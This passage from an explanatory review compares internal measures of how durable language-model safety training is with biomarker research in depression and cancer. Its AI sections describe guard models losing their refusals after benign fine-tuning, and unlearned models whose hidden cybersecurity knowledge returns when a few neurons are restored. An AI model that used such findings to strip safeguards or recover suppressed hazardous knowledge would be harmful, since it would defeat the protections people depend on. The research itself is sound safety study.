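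One reason is that sensitivity changes. During the later fine-tuning, it rose 11.2-fold in one part of the final layer, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Another reason is that the measurement depends on how confidently the model already gives the refusals used to calculate it. Guo and colleagues took these refusals from the model's safety training data, and sensitivity is small when a model has learned an answer well, because there is little left to adjust. Low sensitivity may therefore partly mean that the model currently refuses with confidence, which an ordinary refusal test would also show. For the same reason, the later rise may be as much a result of lost refusals as a cause. That wouldn't explain why sensitivity rose only in the last layers while it kept falling in the middle layers, so the measurement may still help to locate the damage.

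### Guard models that lose both

Behaviour and structure can also fail together. Guard models are classifiers that screen requests before they reach another model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guard models with LoRA on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. They then searched each guard model's responses to 20 harmful prompts for words that indicate a refusal. (The TamperBench study is by a different Hossain and colleagues.)

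The measure of internal separation is the distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the sum of the spreads within the groups, which makes it similar to Cohen's d. A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same set of prompts. It is 1 if prompts that are close together in one model are equally close in the other, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common.

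| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Separation before | Separation after | CKA with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.83 |

Granite Guardian completely lost its refusals and its internal structure, but the result is so extreme that it may not be about safety. Its responses to all 20 prompts were neither refusals nor harmful answers. The distance between the two groups' averages fell from 12.19 to 0.00, so the model no longer distinguished the prompts at all. Activations that had all become zero, perhaps after a numerical error, would produce these values. The training lasted fewer than 200 steps at a low learning rate, which would not normally destroy a model. Somebody should repeat this run before anyone treats it as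 typical of guard models.

In the other two models, separation and refusals moved in opposite directions. WildGuard went from seven refusals to one while its separation rose slightly. LlamaGuard went from one to three while its separation fell. CKA was 0.83 in both, so a developer couldn't have used it to tell which model had become less likely to refuse. Hossain and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CKA and separation predict safety better than how far activations have moved. They point out that the distance between the averages shrank from 11.03 to 7.94 in WildGuard. But it also shrank from 12.34 to 9.97 in LlamaGuard, where refusals increased.

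Counting refusals is a poor way to test these models. LlamaGuard is designed to label requests as safe or unsafe, and even before the later training, 18 of its 20 responses counted as ambiguous. Hossain and colleagues also ran a larger test of WildGuard on four standard collections of harmful requests, with LlamaGuard as the judge. The rate of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, a real loss but much less severe than a fall from seven refusals to one.

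The paper's remedy, a penalty for moving activations in the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, gives some support to the idea that structure matters. With it, Granite Guardian kept a 75% refusal rate, a separation of 0.55 and a CKA of 0.98. WildGuard's attack rate fell to 3.6%, below its starting level, and LlamaGuard's refusal rate rose to 25%.

Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a guard model is brittle when it concentrates its safety information in a few directions, and they recommend measuring this concentration before any later fine-tuning. Their own evidence, however, is a measurement that can only be made after fine-tuning. It is the share of the total movement in activations that fell within the safety directions, which was 77% in Granite Guardian, 65% in WildGuard and 51% in LlamaGuard. These shares match the order of the losses, but with only three models,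 a match would occur by chance one time in six.

### Unlearning that hides knowledge

In the cases so far, a test of behaviour would have exposed the problem. After unlearning, however, a model's behaviour can look safe while the knowledge is still there, and ordinary tests can miss this. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which changing the questions and using strategic prompts gave different results.

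*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined publicly available models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. It compared individual neurons in these models with those in the same models before unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it.

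The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) that some unlearned models scored close to the 25% that guessing would achieve on the usual test. That test has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, which the model answers with a letter from A to D. The researchers then left out the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

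Unlearning hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the network's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In other models, the correct answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be overtaken by another answer just before the output. Unlearning had made neurons that are active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times more active with one method.

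The researchers partly reversed these changes and confirmed that the changes were holding the answers back. In several models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state moved some of the suppressed answers back to first place. Two of the unlearning methods had shifted the activations for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When the researchers cancelled that shift, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

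These findings are a problem for measurements that treat a large internal change as a sign of thorough forgetting. A method that disrupts the network whenever cybersecurity comes up will greatly change the activations on the very prompts a researcher would use to check it, but the knowledge can remain. A low ranking for the correct answer also doesn't prove that a model has lost it. The nine models that failed the second test may have lost the knowledge, or the knowledge may just be better hidden.

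Finding hidden knowledge is also different from forecasting how easily it will return. In a 2024 test recounted by 新智元, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that should have been removed, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first set. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. The ranking of full answers could serve as a forecast only if the 14 models were shown to relearn faster than the other nine in a test like this.

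### A distance measured before relearning

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) come closest to such a forecast in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*. They call forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores nearly all of a model's original accuracy on the forgotten material, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins what the model should have kept. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

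They used four internal measurements to tell these outcomes apart. The first is the cosine between a layer's main direction of variation before unlearning and its main direction afterwards. The second, PCA shift, is how far the average activation has moved along the original model's two main directions. If it has moved 3 units along one and 4 along the other, the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. Averaging this over all layers gives the mean PCA distance. The other two are CKA and the Fisher information.

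Most of the experiments used Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, and trained it to forget scientific abstracts and computer code. After one request to forget, all four measurements had hardly changed, and one round of retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. After 100 successive requests, the result depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The table shows results for gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forgotten text less likely. The original accuracy was 78.9%.

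| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 2.1% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |

At the highest learning rate, the activations moved more than ten times as far, and the knowledge did not come back. The gap was large compared with the variation between four random seeds. Xu and colleagues say the distance predicts recovery, while accuracy after unlearning is too low in all three cases to distinguish them.

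In this table, accuracy gives the same ranking as the distance, so it would have been just as good a guide. But accuracy would not have predicted recovery with their other methods. When they trained the model on random labels, its accuracy fell to 0.4% or less at all three learning rates, but relearning brought it back to about 80% at the two lower rates and only 4.3% at the highest. When they combined gradient ascent with ordinary training on the material to be kept, a model with 9.7% accuracy failed to recover and one with 3.6% recovered fully. However, the mean PCA distances in the table cover only gradient ascent. A developer would also know the learning rate without measuring anything, and any quantity that grows with it would have separated these three cases.

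After relearning, the model that didn't recover had an accuracy of 1.8% on the material it was supposed to keep, down from 65.5%. Here a large distance indicates a ruined model more than a successful deletion.

Xu and colleagues produced more durable forgetting with a method that changes only selected weights. In one run, accuracy on the forgotten material fell to 37.8% and relearning raised it only to 46.9%, though accuracy on the rest also fell, to 55.9%. The mean PCA distance before relearning was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 in the table, where accuracy returned to 80%. The relearning data explain at least part of this difference in recovery. The models in the table were retrained on the forgotten text itself, while this one was retrained on material it was supposed to keep. In the main experiments, a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues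 therefore limit their claim to a fixed relearning procedure and say that precise thresholds are hard to set because they vary with the method and the task.

Another drawback of using relearning from the forgotten text as a test is that it can teach the material afresh, which makes recovery hard to separate from new learning. Some retrained models reached 83.8%, well above the original 78.9%. New learning can't explain everything, since the same retraining failed on the ruined models. Deeb and Roger avoided the problem of new learning by testing on facts that were not in the retraining data.

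The measurements in these studies therefore detect different kinds of change, and several of them come too late for a forecast.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it can miss | When researchers took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of harmful and harmless content | Absence or wholesale removal of safety training | Further training that removes only the refusals | After the modification |
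| Share of a weight edit undone | Direct reversal of the edit | New pathways around it | After later training |
| Sensitivity of refusals to weight changes | Changes near the output | Fragility in a model that currently refuses with confidence | Before and after later training |
| CKA | Breakdown of the model's whole arrangement of prompts | Whether refusals rose or fell | After later training; before and after relearning |
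| Probability of full answers | Knowledge hidden from a multiple-choice test | Knowledge hidden more deeply | After unlearning |
| Mean PCA distance | Severe damage to the network | Differences due to the relearning data | Before and after relearning |

Only Xu and colleagues compared internal measurements with the results of later relearning. They linked a large mean PCA distance to failed recovery, and high CKA and concentrated Fisher information to successful recovery. But they found these links in results they already had, and did not set a cut-off and apply it to new models before retraining them.

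## Brain measurements and response to antidepressants

Psychiatrists have spent more than forty years looking for a similar forecast for patients with depression. Only about half of patients respond to their first antidepressant, and guidelines recommend waiting four to eight weeks before trying another, according to *Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Predicting Treatment Response and Recurrence of Major Depressive Disorder* (Kang and Cho, 2020). A brain measurement that predicted who would improve could spare many people months of ineffective treatment. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is an obvious candidate because it is safe and fairly cheap.

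### What the pooled studies found

Widge and colleagues (2019), in *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers for Treatment Response Prediction in Major Depressive Illness*, collected the studies published between January 2000 and November 2017 that used EEG to predict response to treatment. They found 76 articles on 81 markers, and 53 gave enough detail to pool. The pooled sensitivity was 0.72, the specificity 0.68 and the AUROC 0.76.

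Suppose that 50 of 100 patients would respond to a drug. A marker this accurate would flag 52 patients as likely responders, of whom 36 (69%) would respond. Of the other 48, 14 (29%) would respond. That difference would help a doctor choose a treatment, but Widge and colleagues advised against using EEG for this because they did not trust the studies behind the figures.

Half of the studies had 25 patients or fewer. Of 71 markers reported to be predictive, only six had been tested, by cross-validation or any other method, on patients not used to build the marker, and three of those six came from the same first author. Of 36 studies that tested several EEG features, 24 reported no correction for the number of tests. No study was a planned repeat of an earlier one in new patients with the same drugs and outcome measures.

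Some markers changed direction between studies. Several studies found that cordance, a measure computed from the strength of the brain's rhythms, fell during the first week of treatment in patients who later responded, but two others found that it rose. To give EEG the best possible chance, Widge and colleagues counted both results as successes and used the best figure when a study had analysed one marker in several ways. The pooled accuracy is therefore probably too high, even before accounting for unpublished studies.

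### How chance can produce such figures

A small study can get a statistically significant result only if it finds a large difference between patients who respond and those who don't. If a study tests a marker unrelated to response on 12 responders and 13 non-responders, the groups' averages must differ by at least 0.83 standard deviations to be significant at the usual 5% level. About one worthless marker in twenty will pass by luck, and those that pass will show an average difference of about 1.0 standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. If journals published only significant results, a literature on worthless markers alone would look about as accurate as the one Widge and colleagues reviewed.

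The close match is partly a coincidence, since the real studies varied in size and some published results were negative. Still, it makes the pooled accuracy poor evidence that EEG markers work, though it doesn't prove that they are worthless. Large studies are much less vulnerable to this selection. With 1,000 patients, it would give worthless markers an average AUROC of only about 0.54.

One EEG recording offers so many measurements that researchers can find a false positive without hiding nineteen failed studies for each success. Rajpurkar, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model Based on Pretreatment Symptoms*, analysed trial data in which each recording covered 26 places on the scalp and five frequency bands. That gives 130 measurements before anyone calculates a ratio or compares the left side with the right. A team that tests 20 independent features at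 the 5% level, without correcting for multiple tests, has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if none of the features predicts response.

Reviewers can look for signs of selective publication by plotting results against study size. Without selective publication, small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the true value and large ones should cluster near it, so the plot should look like a symmetrical funnel. In Widge and colleagues' plot, small studies with weak results were missing, and reported accuracy rose as samples got smaller. Chance alone would produce a funnel this lopsided less than once in ten million times. Lee and colleagues retrained seven models to test their fragility score, which would be a small sample even for a study predicting response to antidepressants.

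### Alpha asymmetry in a trial of 1,008 patients

Alpha waves are electrical rhythms of about 8 to 12 cycles per second, and stronger alpha usually means that the brain area beneath is less active. *A review of critical brain oscillations in depression* (Tsai, Li and Juan, 2023) traces interest in alpha asymmetry, the difference in alpha between the two sides of the head, to Henriques and Davidson, who found more alpha over the left front of the brain in depressed people than in healthy ones. According to *Mechanisms of antidepressant resistance*, Bruder and colleagues then reported that asymmetry also differed between patients who responded to fluoxetine (Prozac) and those who did not. Later attempts to reproduce the asymmetry findings had mixed results.

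A much larger trial, iSPOT-D, enrolled 1,008 adults with depression between 2008 and 2013 and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of escitalopram, sertraline or venlafaxine. *Quantitative Electroencephalography in Guiding Treatment of Major Depression* (Schiller, 2019) summarizes the alpha results: the strength of alpha at the front or back of the head was not related to outcome, and alpha asymmetry did not distinguish patients from healthy people. Schiller is affiliated with a company that sells an EEG-based guide to medication, but these results do not favor EEG.

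Women with relatively more alpha over the right front of the brain tended to respond well to escitalopram and sertraline, but this link did not appear for venlafaxine. The first two drugs are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which act mainly on one chemical messenger, while venlafaxine acts on two.

If this finding is real, it is more useful than the original claim because the marker would be predictive. But chance easily produces results like this. Two sexes and three drugs make six groups, and a pattern in two of them is much less surprising than a pattern across the whole trial.

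After more than a decade, the link between alpha asymmetry and response to SSRIs in women is still a hypothesis, and other trials have not settled it. Xiao, Woodham and colleagues (2026), in *Neurophysiological Correlates of Neuroanatomical Dimensions in Major Depressive Disorder*, examined 237 patients from two trials and found lower frontal alpha asymmetry in those who later responded. If they subtracted the left side from the right, as Rajpurkar and colleagues did, a lower value means relatively less alpha on the right, the opposite of the pattern in the iSPOT-D women. But their sample also included men and patients who received a placebo, so the study was not a direct replication.

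### Improvement with or without the drug

EMBARC, one of the two trials that supplied Xiao and colleagues' patients, randomly assigned patients to sertraline or a placebo for eight weeks. The placebo group lets researchers distinguish a prognostic marker from a predictive one. They could not do this with iSPOT-D for drug treatment as a whole, because everyone in that trial took an active drug.

EMBARC tested theta waves (about 4 to 8 cycles per second) in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain involved in emotion. An earlier review by Pizzagalli had found that higher activity there before treatment was associated with a better response in 19 of 23 studies. In EMBARC, 248 patients had usable recordings, and those with more activity in this region had lower depression scores after eight weeks. The measurement accounted for 8.5% of the variation in outcome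 beyond what clinical and demographic information explained.

However, the forecast worked equally well for sertraline and the placebo. The marker is therefore prognostic and doesn't help doctors choose which patients should get the drug.

Theta is uncertain even as a prognostic marker, because iSPOT-D found the reverse. Its patients with high theta in the same region were less likely to respond. The iSPOT-D researchers suggested that the difference might come from the drugs, how many earlier treatments had failed, or electrode placement. A clinic cannot use the marker without knowing which direction applies to its patients.

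The Antidepressant Treatment Response (ATR) index came closer to guiding a choice of drug. It combines alpha and theta measurements taken before treatment and after the first week. In the BRITE-MD trial, patients took escitalopram for a week, then researchers randomly assigned them to stay on it, switch to bupropion or take both. They evaluated 220 patients after seven weeks. Among those who stayed on escitalopram, 68% of high scorers responded, compared with 28% of low scorers. Among low scorers who switched to bupropion, 53% responded.

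Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most EEG studies provide, but it doesn't establish that the index is predictive, because bupropion might have helped high scorers just as much. Widge and colleagues add that ATR had predicted response to different drugs only in its developers' own tests, and that the version in the published results differed slightly from the one in the trial's protocol.

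In an earlier analysis of 73 BRITE-MD patients, the change in depression score after one week also predicted response, though only ATR predicted full remission. Scoring depression by interview costs less than an EEG, so the EEG is worth adding only if it improves the prediction.

### Moving a model to another trial

Many newer studies use a computer to search for combinations of EEG features that predict response. They usually check the model by cross-validation, in which researchers divide the patients into several groups, build the model on all but one group, test it on the remaining group, and repeat this until each group has served as the test. Cross-validation helps expose a model that has only memorized its data, but the test patients still come from the same trial, with the same clinics, equipment and admission rules.

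Bailey and colleagues used this method to predict who would benefit from repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment that applies magnetic pulses to the brain. Their model used 54 EEG features and reached a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 89%, averaged over 5,000 repetitions of the cross-validation. However, only 12 of the 50 patients had responded, and repeating the cross-validation does not increase the number of responders. The group found that responders had higher theta connectivity, a measure of how closely theta rhythms in different areas are linked. Tsai and colleagues report that the same group later obtained conflicting results from a larger dataset and concluded that theta connectivity might not be a stable predictor.

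High scores can also come from something other than the brain measurement. Rajpurkar and colleagues used EEG and initial symptoms to predict how much each of 21 symptoms would improve in 518 iSPOT-D patients. (Of the original 1,008, 286 had dropped out and another 204 lacked usable data.) The researchers scored the model by the probability that it would correctly pick which of two patients improved more. This probability was at least 0.8 for 12 symptoms, including 0.963 for loss of insight, but only 0.662 for depressed mood, the central symptom of the illness.

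The reason is probably that few patients had lost insight to begin with. The average improvement on that symptom was 0.08 points, and a patient who starts at zero cannot improve. A model can therefore score well by identifying who has the symptom, without learning anything about response to the drug. The patient's initial score for early waking supplied 64% of the information the model used to predict change in that symptom. *Skin-Deep* has a similar problem with Mistral-7B-v0.3, which had little safety to lose before retraining.

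In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, 2024), Chekroud and colleagues built models to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to antipsychotic drugs, then tested whether the models worked across trials. The models were accurate within the trial that supplied their data, but did no better than chance in other trials. Combining data from several trials did not improve predictions for a trial that was left out.

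One EEG model for depression has done better. Xiao and colleagues describe a classifier trained on data from patients in CAN-BIND, a Canadian study in which everyone took escitalopram, and tested on patients in EMBARC. The table shows its balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing at random would score 50% on average.

| Patients | Treatment | Balanced accuracy |
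|---|---|---|
| CAN-BIND, internal validation | Escitalopram | 64.2% |
| EMBARC | Sertraline | 63.7% |
| EMBARC | Placebo | 48.7% |

The accuracy hardly fell in a separate trial with a different SSRI, which is some of the best evidence that EEG recordings taken before treatment contain information about response. Accuracy dropped to chance in the placebo group, which suggests that the recordings predict response to the drug and not just improvement in general. This second conclusion is less secure, because if the two EMBARC groups had about 90 patients each, as in Xiao and colleagues' own sample, the 15-point gap in accuracy between them is only about twice its standard error and could be considerably smaller in another trial.

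The classifier is also too inaccurate to help much with a single patient. If half of 100 patients respond, it would predict the outcome correctly for roughly 64 of the 100, compared with 50 for a coin flip. Xiao and colleagues write that no biomarker yet reliably predicts an individual's response.

Their own work begins with brain scans instead of EEG. In earlier research, they sorted patients into one group with relatively well-preserved brain tissue and another with slight reductions across much of the brain. The first group improved more on an SSRI than on a placebo, while the second improved little on either. The researchers have since found support for the two profiles in 37,235 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. This makes it more likely that the profiles reflect real biological differences, but doesn't test whether they predict response to treatment in a new trial.

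Xiao and colleagues found no EEG differences between the profiles that remained significant after adjusting for age, sex and study site. Differences appeared only when they also divided patients by whether they had improved. Among patients who improved on the placebo, they compared 16 people with one profile to 19 with the other, so even a consortium with dozens of researchers can end up with groups as small as those in the older studies.

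### Trials that choose patients by a marker

A stricter test is to fix a marker in advance, recruit patients who have it, and compare the drug with a placebo. Alto Neuroscience, an American company founded on this approach, tested a drug called ALTO-100 this way, selecting patients by performance on memory tests rather than by EEG. In October 2024 the company announced that the drug had not reduced depressive symptoms more than the placebo in these patients. Alto's chief medical officer, Adam Savitz, acknowledged in Psychiatric Times (2024) that the trial had failed to replicate the clinical results of an earlier, smaller trial.

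Alto Neuroscience later reported that the drug had a clinically meaningful effect in a preplanned secondary analysis. It also reported signs that the marker separated patients as intended among those confirmed to have taken the drug. Patients who take their pills reliably may differ in other ways from those who don't, so limiting an analysis to them loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives. The trial still failed, but these results are a reason to run another.

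Alto Neuroscience has not yet completed the main test of its EEG marker. The marker is for ALTO-300 (agomelatine), which patients take in addition to an antidepressant that has not helped them enough. The company reported positive results from a first study of 239 patients, 110 of whom had an EEG before taking the drug. Market Inference (2026) describes the follow-up, a placebo-controlled trial with about 320 patients. The main comparison covers about 200 who have the EEG marker and measures the change in their depression scores after six weeks.

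In 2024 Alto Neuroscience expected the trial's results in the first half of 2025, and a year later it expected them in mid-2026. The trial passed an interim analysis in February 2025 and continued. According to Quartr's *Alto Neuroscience (ANRO) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026), results are now due in the first half of 2027, followed in the middle of that year by a trial of ALTO-100 in bipolar depression. ALTO-100's failure is therefore the only result so far from the company's two placebo-controlled trials of marker-selected patients with major depression.

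If ALTO-300 beats the placebo in patients with the marker, that alone won't show that the marker was needed, because the drug might work equally well in everyone. The trial also includes patients without the marker, as Psychiatric Times reported, so the researchers can compare the drug's benefit in the two groups. But if about 120 patients lack the marker and half of each group takes the placebo, the difference in benefit would have to be about 0.65 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the average advantage of most antidepressants over a placebo, so the trial could easily show that the drug works without showing whether the marker helps predict who benefits.

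### Who relapses after stopping

Nearly all of these studies end after six to eight weeks and measure who has improved by then. Reversion in a language model is closer to relapse, in which a patient who has improved becomes ill again. Doctors usually advise patients to keep taking an antidepressant for six months to a year after they recover. Kang and Cho wrote in 2020 that there were no predictors of who would have a recurrence after stopping the medication.

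Researchers know more about recurrence in general, much of it from asking patients about their symptoms and history. Depression is more likely to return in people who first had it at an early age, whose relatives have had mental disorders, or who still have mild symptoms between episodes. Persistent sleep problems are a warning sign in people over 60. Genetic studies have been less successful, and recent searches across the whole genome found no variant reliably linked to recurrent depression.

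Brain measurements have produced a few leads. One EEG study linked the risk of recurrence to an altered response to positive words, seen in gamma activity, the fastest of the commonly studied brain rhythms. In a five-year follow-up of patients in ordinary care, adding brain scans to clinical information improved predictions of their outcomes. Neither result isolates the effect of stopping a drug. Some patients relapse while still taking it, so a marker identified by studying only people who stopped might pick out those who would have relapsed anyway. To find out who needs to continue, researchers would have to measure recovered patients and then randomly assign them to continue or stop.

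The parallel with language models is also imperfect because stopping a drug removes the treatment, whereas later fine-tuning starts from the safety-trained weights and changes them. Relapse after stopping a drug shows how well an improvement lasts without treatment, but not how well it withstands a new disturbance. The finding about mild remaining symptoms may carry over more easily. Two models that refuse every test request can still differ in how much probability they assign to complying, and researchers could measure that before later fine-tuning without looking at the activations.

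## Tumour markers that replicated and tumour markers that did not

Cancer medicine has had more success than psychiatry in finding measurements that show which drug a patient should get. Doctors have relied on some tumour markers for years, and repeated trials support them. Other markers looked just as promising but failed, in one case after doctors had begun using them to choose patients' chemotherapy.

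### Markers tied to the drug's target

HER2 is a protein that helps breast cancer cells grow. In 20% to 30% of patients the tumour makes too much of it, which makes them likely to benefit from trastuzumab (Herceptin), an antibody that targets the marker itself. According to *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, the HER2 test transformed breast cancer treatment, but laboratories struggled to apply it consistently. In 2002, results from local laboratories differed substantially from those of a central laboratory in two clinical trials. Specialists also disagreed about the cut-off, and ten years later it was still unclear whether patients just below it would benefit. A false negative can deprive a patient of a life-saving drug, while a false positive exposes a patient to a risk of heart damage for little likely benefit.

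Mutations in the KRAS gene show which patients with bowel cancer will not benefit from the antibodies cetuximab and panitumumab. Both drugs block EGFR, a protein on the cell surface that passes on signals to grow. The KRAS protein carries these signals further into the cell. As *Biomarkers of benefit from cetuximab-based therapy in metastatic colorectal cancer* explains, mutations can lock this protein in its active form. The signal then continues even if a drug blocks EGFR.

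The first conclusive evidence came from a trial that randomly assigned 463 patients to panitumumab or supportive care alone. Researchers later tested 427 of the tumours for KRAS mutations. *KRAS mutation testing in the treatment of metastatic colorectal cancer* reports that panitumumab shrank the tumours of 21 of 124 patients without a mutation and none of 84 with one. The test is therefore better at identifying patients who won't respond to the drug than those who will, since five in six patients without a mutation did not respond.

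Cancer trials usually report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients in two groups get worse or die. A ratio of 0.5 means that patients on the drug get worse or die at half the rate of the others, and a ratio of 1 means there is no difference. *Efficacy of the monoclonal antibody EGFR inhibitors* gives a hazard ratio for panitumumab of 0.45 in patients without a KRAS mutation and 0.99 in patients with one.

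This analysis looked back at a finished trial, so its result could have been due to chance. But by June 2008 two more randomized trials had given similar results for cetuximab. *Panitumumab and irinotecan versus irinotecan alone* reports that, because of this evidence, the organizers of PICCOLO, a British trial that had recruited 494 of a planned 1,269 patients, stopped giving panitumumab to patients with KRAS mutations. In a later analysis of another cetuximab trial, CRYSTAL, the hazard ratio for death was 0.69 in patients without a mutation in KRAS or a related gene and 1.05 in patients with one, according to *Molecular and genetic targets within metastatic colorectal cancer*.

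*A phase 3 trial evaluating panitumumab plus best supportive care* then tested the wider set of mutations in a planned analysis. The hazard ratio for death was 0.70 in patients without a mutation and 0.99 in patients with one. The second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 2.00) because the trial had excluded patients with the most common KRAS mutations.

### A drug that helps one group and harms the other

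Gefitinib (Iressa), a lung cancer pill, also blocks EGFR. *Advances in the Use of Targeted Therapies* reports that about 10% of patients in early studies responded dramatically to drugs of this type, and that nobody knew why. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved gefitinib in 2003. It restricted the drug after a large trial in 2005 found no significant gain in survival over a placebo, according to *Clinical Efficacy and Toxicity of Anti-EGFR Therapy in Common Cancers*.

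The explanation turned out to be mutations in the EGFR gene itself. The best evidence comes from IPASS, a trial that randomly assigned 1,217 East Asian patients to gefitinib or chemotherapy. All had adenocarcinoma, a common form of lung cancer, and had smoked little or not at all. In the whole trial, the hazard ratio for progression or death was 0.74 in favour of gefitinib. Half the patients in each group had got worse or died within about six months, but after a year 24.9% of those on gefitinib were alive without progression, compared with 6.7% on chemotherapy, as *Advances in molecular-based personalized non-small-cell lung cancer therapy* reports.

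Researchers had usable tumour samples from 437 patients. The table combines hazard ratios from *Gefitinib or carboplatin-paclitaxel in pulmonary adenocarcinoma* with response rates from *Epidermal Growth Factor Receptor Tyrosine Kinase Inhibitors for Elderly Patients*.

| EGFR mutation | Patients | Responded to gefitinib | Responded to chemotherapy | Hazard ratio, gefitinib against chemotherapy |
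|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 261 | 71.2% | 47.3% | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.64) |
| Absent | 176 | 1.1% | 23.5% | 2.85 (2.05 to 3.98) |

Compared with patients on chemotherapy, patients on gefitinib got worse or died at about half the rate if they had the mutation and at nearly three times the rate if they did not, so the average for the whole trial hid two opposite effects.

If everyone in IPASS had taken gefitinib, the researchers would have found a 70-point gap in response rates between patients with and without the mutation, and a typical time to progression or death of 9.5 months against 1.5 (figures from *EGFR Mutations in Indian Lung Cancer Patients*). That very strong correlation would not have shown how much of the gap was due to the drug. Patients with the mutation also responded better to chemotherapy, by 24 points, so about a third of the 70-point gap is prognostic. The other 46 points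 are predictive, because response rates were 24 points higher on gefitinib than on chemotherapy in patients with the mutation and 22 points lower in those without it. ecancer's *Final results from landmark trial confirm survival benefits of EGFR mutations* also reports that patients with the mutation lived longer on either treatment.

A purely prognostic marker could not make gefitinib the better drug in one group and the worse drug in the other. This reversal holds whether the drug's effect is measured as a difference in percentage points or as a ratio, whereas some markers look predictive only on the first scale. A doctor should therefore choose the drug according to the test result.

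The evidence is limited because nearly two-thirds of the patients had no usable sample, and the researchers treated the analysis as exploratory even though they had planned it. *Review of EGFR TKIs in Metastatic NSCLC, Including Ongoing Trials* reports that patients with the mutation lived about equally long whichever treatment they started with (21.6 and 21.9 months), probably because many later switched to the other one. The mutation therefore predicts which drug will hold the cancer back longer as a first treatment, but this does not show that it predicts who will live longer. In two later trials, the cancer typically progressed after 10.8 months on gefitinib and 5.4 on chemotherapy in one, and after 9.2 and 6.3 months in the other. Both trials enrolled only patients with the mutation, so they confirm the benefit for those patients but do not retest the harm to patients without it.

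IPASS also showed that a marker can mislead even when it has a plausible link to the drug's target. Gefitinib blocks EGFR, and some tumours carry extra copies of the EGFR gene. *Biomarker Analyses and Final Overall Survival Results* found that extra copies predicted benefit only because many of those tumours also had the EGFR mutation. In patients with extra copies and no mutation, the hazard ratio was 3.85, so gefitinib was much worse for them than chemotherapy.

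All three successful markers involve the drug's target or the signal it controls, so researchers had a reason to test them before seeing any correlation. For KRAS and EGFR, randomized trials also compared treatments in patients with and without the mutation, and other trials supported the results. Among measurements inside language models, persona directions have the strongest evidence of a similar causal link, because researchers have changed them and seen misalignment change. But none of the studies of persona directions tested whether one safety method works better than another in models with a particular reading on those directions.

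### The Duke signatures

In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University published a way to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. They picked the laboratory-grown cancer cell lines that were most sensitive and most resistant to a drug, then looked for the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. They combined these genes into a "signature" that they could apply to a patient's tumour. The work attracted wide attention. A later study estimated that choosing treatments this way could raise the response rate in a group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

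This method is very prone to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental patterns in the data used to build it. The signature for the drug doxorubicin came from 12,558 measurements of gene activity in each of only 22 cell lines. Even if none of the genes were related to the drug, more than 600 would differ significantly between the groups by chance. But Potti and colleagues reported that their signatures also worked on new samples.

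Two statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, whose colleagues wanted to use the method, could not reproduce those results. Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, reconstructed what had gone wrong:

- In the doxorubicin data, someone had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" for the cell lines. Of 122 patient samples in the test, only 84 were distinct, and one appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.
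- The published gene lists for two other drugs, cisplatin and pemetrexed, were off by one row, so they named the wrong genes.
- Four genes in the cisplatin list did not come from the analysis at all. The Duke team had cited these genes as evidence that the signature made biological sense, but the equipment used could not even measure two of them.
- For the best single-drug prediction in the breast cancer study, the published AUROC was 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes got 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

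Without the errors, the method's predictions were no better than chance. Swapped labels are especially dangerous in a test that guides treatment, because an otherwise accurate signature would then lead doctors to give a drug to the patients least likely to benefit.

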